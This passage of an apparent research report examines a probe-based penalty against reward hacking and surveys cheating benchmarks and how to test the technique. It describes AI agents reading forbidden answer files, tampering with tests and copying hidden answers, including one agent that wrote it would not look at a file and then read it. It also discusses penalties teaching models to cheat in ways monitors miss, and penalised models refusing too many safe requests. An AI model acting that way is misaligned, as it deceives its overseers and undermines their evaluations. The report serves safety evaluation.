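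change in p = η × p × (1 − p) × (average reward of score-minded rollouts − average reward of the others)

The next table uses invented rewards and a step size of 0.5.

| Situation | Score-minded share | Their average reward | Others' average reward | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating works | 40% | 0.9 | 0.6 | +3.6 points |
| A penalty catches the cheats | 40% | 0.2 | 0.6 | −4.8 points |
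| Score-minded rollouts stop cheating | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| They find a cheat that escapes the penalty | 20% | 0.9 | 0.6 | +2.4 points |

The penalty weakens the motive at first, because score-minded rollouts are the ones that cheat. Once they stop cheating, they get as much reward as the others, so the penalty no longer weakens the motive, and a fifth of rollouts remain score-minded. A developer who tracked only cheating would think the training had completely succeeded. Hu and colleagues warn that penalties can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. If that happens, training starts to strengthen the motive again.

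So a penalty may weaken the motive while the model still cheats openly, then leave the rest in place once the open cheating stops. How much of the motive remains would depend on whether the model drops the motive or the cheating first.

The second term of the Price equation matters when the trait is an internal signal, because training can change the score a probe gives the same text. Soubki and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments on internal traits by training only the layers after the one they measured, so the same text kept the same score.

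The effects of targeting the motive directly are also hard to predict. Puria points out that inoculation prompting is meant to link cheating to following instructions, but might instead reinforce reward-seeking and tie it to the settings where developers use the prompt. Another proposal is to remove information about graders from a model's training text. Puria would probably support removing details of particular training environments, but worries about removing general knowledge of how grading works. Models may currently follow automated graders to the letter partly because they recognise them, and pay more attention to what people mean when a person is judging. A model that could no longer tell the difference might treat people's requests just as literally.

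### What the November study tested

In their experiments on cheating, Fel and colleagues measured behaviour and the accuracy of probes, but they neither changed the model's beliefs about its grader nor tested whether its training had affected unrelated kinds of misbehaviour.

The chess result comes closest to a test of motive, because the model followed the rule in a game where it had never been penalized. But a model would do the same if it had learned to predict a penalty for opening forbidden files, or had picked up a habit of leaving them alone. Habit is the most likely explanation, because the model's behavior changed quickly with training on a single game, and a habit can form without the model representing the grader at all.

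The grader gap could help answer this. Researchers would measure it on the original Qwen3.5-9B, the model that ordinary RL taught to cheat, and the models trained with Goodfire's penalty. The choice between comprehensions and loops would be a good test because it doesn't involve forbidden files. A smaller gap than the original model's would be evidence that the penalty had weakened the motive to seek a high score. An unchanged gap would suggest that the model had learned only a habit of cheating less, and a larger gap would mean that the motive had grown stronger even though the model cheated less.

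A second version of the test could use the forbidden file. One copy of the penalised model would read documents in which the grader rewards opening such files and the developer forbids it, and the other copy would read the reverse. If the first copy started opening the file again, the penalty had probably taught it what to avoid under one grader. If neither copy did, the reason could be a firm habit or a weakened motive, so the researchers would also need the test on coding style.

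Both versions need the check that was desirable for Olmo, because a model of this size may not connect the documents with its own training. The researchers could run the test on a Qwen model deliberately trained to please its grader. If that model showed no gap, the test would be too insensitive to reveal anything about Goodfire's penalty. Tests for emergent misalignment would be less useful here, because opening a file in a number game is a mild cheat, and even the open models that learned much more serious cheats often showed little misbehaviour for a penalty to prevent.

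## How could outsiders check Goodfire's claim?

Outsiders can test much of the claim without Goodfire's help. Anyone can download Qwen3.5-9B, and Fel and colleagues' paper gives the penalty's formula, the layer it reads and the number of attempts at each problem. It is unclear whether Goodfire has also released its training code, the trained models or the cheating directions.

An outside group that had the trained models could run new tests without paying for any training. If it had the code, it could repeat the training on other tasks. A group that has only the paper must rebuild the experiment, and if its version failed, it would be hard to tell whether the technique or the rebuilding was at fault. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by publishing the code for GRAFT with their paper. Such checks don't always need a large laboratory. For example, vigji ran the reward-seeking test on Olmo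 while taking a course.

### What a fair test needs

The penalty has settings, such as its weight and the layer it reads, that researchers can adjust until the results look good. A fair test would fix these settings before anyone saw the technique's results on new tasks. Ward and colleagues' Countdown-Code would be a convenient source of those tasks, because the number game is similar but the cheats are different. If researchers built the direction from only one of its three cheats, they could test whether the internal signal also detected the other two.

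The test should also use more than one family of models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits, while GPT-OSS models much more readily spread their cheating to new coding problems. Goodfire's Qwen model learned to open a forbidden file within ten updates, so Qwen can learn an easy cheat quickly. But a penalty that keeps cheating from spreading in Qwen might work less well in GPT-OSS. Ai2's Olmo, which Goodfire has already studied, would be another good choice.

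Researchers need to define cheating before they look at the results. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, argues that a test's validity depends on whether solutions violate the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. That makes the definition easier to apply, because researchers don't have to work out the model's intent. They still have to decide, for example, whether a failed attempt to cheat counts.

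Outsiders would need to do several training runs because RL results can vary from run to run. In Goodfire's experiment, filtering prevented cheating in one run and failed in two. Goodfire tested each version of the penalty in three runs, which is too few to rule out occasional failure. If the penalty had a one in five chance of failing in each run, all three runs would still succeed about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). It would take 14 runs to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%.

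Finally, the test has to measure honest work separately from cheating, since a model that gives up on every task never cheats. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), a program the agent can't access recomputes the right answer, and a second check searches the logs for cheating. A run can therefore count as both correct and dishonest. Goodfire's honest solve rate serves the same purpose on Countdown.

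All of this measures behaviour. Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that a model can seek reward without cheating, so testing a claim about motive would need a different measure, such as the grader gap.

### What the benchmarks count as cheating

Outsiders don't have to invent the tasks. Several public benchmarks measure cheating, though they differ in what they count.

The broadest benchmark is *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety. It has ten categories, from mathematical research to board games. In most of them, the researchers plant a clue that leads to an answer the agent isn't supposed to use. One task asks the agent, as part of a competition, to work out a photograph's location from what is visible in it. The photograph's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. Noticing the clue is allowed, but trying to read or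 use the file is cheating, even if the attempt fails.

CheatBench's prompts mostly rely on common sense to rule out the shortcut. An interviewer who asks for a writing sample, for instance, doesn't need to forbid copying another candidate's story. This makes CheatBench a harder test for Goodfire's technique than the chess puzzles were. The cheat is often similar, opening a file that contains the answer, but the model has to recognise for itself that it shouldn't do this.

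The benchmark evaluates agents on what they do, regardless of what they write about it. In one protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 had seven designs rejected and then found a colleague's submission. It wrote that it shouldn't look at the file, but read the beginning of it in its next action.

Thaman's benchmark uses longer technical jobs and six categories of cheating, including tampering with the grader, faking the output of earlier steps and reading files meant only for the grader. In one example, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain records from a large log, a task that takes about eight steps. It finished in two by finding a hidden file with the answers and copying them. When the researchers removed access to that file, o3 solved the task honestly.

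*EvilGenie* by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) is narrower, with 154 hard programming problems. It counts an agent as cheating if it alters the tests or writes the expected answers into its program. Some programs worked for many inputs but didn't solve the general problem, for example by returning zero whenever the input was large. The researchers call these heuristic solutions and count them separately, because they may be a model's best effort. On the 145 clearly specified problems, Anthropic's Claude Code cheated 2.1% of the time, but the figure would be 22.8% if heuristic solutions counted as cheating.

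*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid, and a prompt that stressed validity lowered the cheating rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in early December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

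| Test | What counts as cheating | Published rates |
|---|---|---|
| CheatBench (Phan and colleagues) | Mostly, trying to use a planted answer or forbidden help | 11.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 77.9% (Grok 4.7) |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark (Thaman) | Any of six kinds of exploit | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| EvilGenie (Gabor and colleagues) | Writing in the test answers or altering the tests | 0.7% to 2.1% for three coding agents on clear problems |
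| *BAITBENCH* | Using planted shortcuts that inflate the score | 57.1% across seven agents |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker (Gray Swan) | Cheating in any of 25 scenarios | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

### Why the rates are not comparable

The same model can have very different cheating rates on different tests. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but in 34% of peralice's rollouts on a task with a planted shortcut. Model rankings can also change. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more than Grok 4.7 in Gray Swan's scenarios, but slightly less on CheatBench. Goodfire's cheating rates of 50% to 96% for three open-weight models included solutions recited from memory, which most of these tests don't measure.

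Some of the differences come from the tasks. In EvilGenie, nine problems had tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. OpenAI's Codex wrote in the expected answers on four of these nine, but on only one of the 145 clear problems. A benchmark with more faulty problems would therefore show more cheating by the same agent. Phan and colleagues found that the cheating rate also fell sharply when one sentence of a chess prompt changed. An earlier version had asked agents to beat the best chess programs, while the new one asked them to demonstrate their ability against other players.

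The harness, the software through which a model uses a computer, can matter even more. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases on average with its developer's harness and 96.6% with a general-purpose one. GPT-6 Astra's averages were close, at 51.7% and 49.2%, but with the general-purpose harness its rate fell from 90% to 50% in mathematics and rose from 70% to 90% in biology. A comparison between a model trained with Goodfire's penalty and one trained without it should therefore use the same harness for both.

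A small model may also get a low score because it fails to find the opportunity. On matched CheatBench tasks, older models such as GPT-5 came across fewer of the planted clues than current ones, and they were less likely to cheat when they did find one. The two effects are easy to separate:

cheating rate = share of runs that find the clue × share of those runs that then cheat

Suppose one model finds the clue in 80% of runs and uses it in half of those runs, so it cheats 40% of the time. Another finds the clue in only 20% of runs but uses it every time, so it cheats 20% of the time. The second model looks better, although it is more likely to cheat once it finds the clue. For a nine-billion-parameter model like Goodfire's, researchers would need to report both how often the model finds the clue and how often it then uses it.

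Even if a model doesn't cheat in 40 independent runs, its true cheating rate could be as high as about 7%, using the usual 95% confidence level. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

### What should the technique be compared with?

On Countdown, Goodfire compared its penalty with ordinary RL, which produced a model that cheated every time. A developer whose model cheats in only 1% or 4% of runs would instead want to know whether the penalty improves on what the developer already does.

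The low rates suggest that some developers have effective methods, published or not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model in its analysis of cybersecurity tests tried to cheat some of the time. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less, so AISI thinks the details of training have a large effect. CheatBench results also support this view. The average cheating rate fell from 48.8% for Claude Opus 5 to about 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, with both models running in Claude Code. These averages exclude sycophancy, which the benchmark scores differently. Anthropic evidently made a change that reduced cheating, but it can't be identified from the scores.

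These methods may still leave a lot to fix. Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of the ten categories, but it cheated in 62% of runs in mathematical research, where the task was to prove an open conjecture. Thaman found that models with almost no cheating on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Gabor and colleagues likewise caution that the decline in cheating they saw in Anthropic's reasoning models may mean that it has moved to harder problems. Goodfire's penalty would be most useful on these harder tasks, but nobody has tried it on them.

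A useful comparison would have at least three groups. One would get ordinary RL. A second would get the best published precautions: tasks with the known loopholes closed, clear instructions and a strong monitor that reads the model's text. A third would get the same precautions plus Goodfire's penalty. The second group would be hard to beat, because simple precautions can prevent much of the cheating. In Thaman's benchmark, closing off shortcuts in the environment removed 87.7% of the cheating without reducing the number of tasks solved.

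Small improvements also take many more rollouts to detect. If models cheated in 4% of rollouts with the precautions alone and 2% with the penalty added, researchers would need about 1,140 rollouts from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need several training runs in each group, since rollouts from a single model don't measure how much results vary between runs.

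Outsiders can approximate current practice, but a test that includes a developer's unpublished methods would have to take place inside a company such as OpenAI.

### Goodfire's interests and its access to OpenAI

Goodfire sells a product called Silico for analysing models, and good results on cheating help sell it. OpenAI is an especially valuable customer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* describes months of talks about "a possible acquisition or partnership". Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. The reported price was more than $5 billion. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

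A commercial interest can affect which experiments a company runs, which comparisons it includes and how it presents the results, even when the results are correct. In presenting the September study, for example, Goodfire claimed in the title of its post that it can catch reward hacking "at scale". *AI也會偷懶？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports a more mixed result from the paper itself. On one set of coding tasks, with equal rates of false alarms, the probe did better than a language-model monitor for Kimi K3 but worse for GLM 5.2. The researchers also acknowledged that they had not fully tuned that monitor, so a better prompt might change the comparison.

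The November paper likewise reports failures, including the sycophancy experiment and the models that refused too many safe requests, which is a reason to take it seriously. But TIME's exclusive, the first public description, was published before most experts could examine the evidence.

Goodfire's new role at OpenAI could make a much larger test possible. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and study its models with Goodfire's own platform. Their main tasks are monitoring training runs, debugging and alignment. That could give them access to a leading model's internal activations during training, which outsiders lack. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

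After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also has its own reasons to want evidence that it can control cheating, and Goodfire, as its supplier, has reasons to keep OpenAI happy. If the penalty failed at full scale, neither company would gain much from publicising the failure. OpenAI's protocols for its outside assessors cover conflicts of interest and publication, but Goodfire would still be judging its own method.

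Other outside groups working at OpenAI are better placed to judge Goodfire's claim. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, setting its own priorities within the agreed limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as reward hacking. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

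These groups also have limited access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that the programme falls far short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

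Access to the training run matters more than access to messages for testing Goodfire's penalty. OpenAI could train two copies of a model from the same point and apply the penalty to only one. Goodfire would supply the penalty, and METR or another group would choose the test tasks and count the cheating. If all of them agreed beforehand to publish the results, the public would find out even if the penalty failed. OpenAI has not announced such a test.

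### Replication and adoption so far

No outside group appears to have published a replication of the November technique by early December 2026. Only a month had passed, so the lack of a replication is weak evidence either way. The closest independent comparison is Wong and colleagues' earlier work, in which a simple probe penalty usually failed. They used a different model, tasks and penalty, so their result doesn't contradict Goodfire's result on Countdown.

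There is also no public sign that a developer has adopted the technique. OpenAI's agreement covers monitoring and debugging, which don't require a penalty based on internal signals. In September, 林 reported that Base Labs would work with Hugging Face and Goodfire to develop and publish methods for training and monitoring open models. Baseten, a company that hosts models, planned to build these methods into its service. An open test of the penalty would fit that project well, but the project's announcement came about seven weeks before the November paper.
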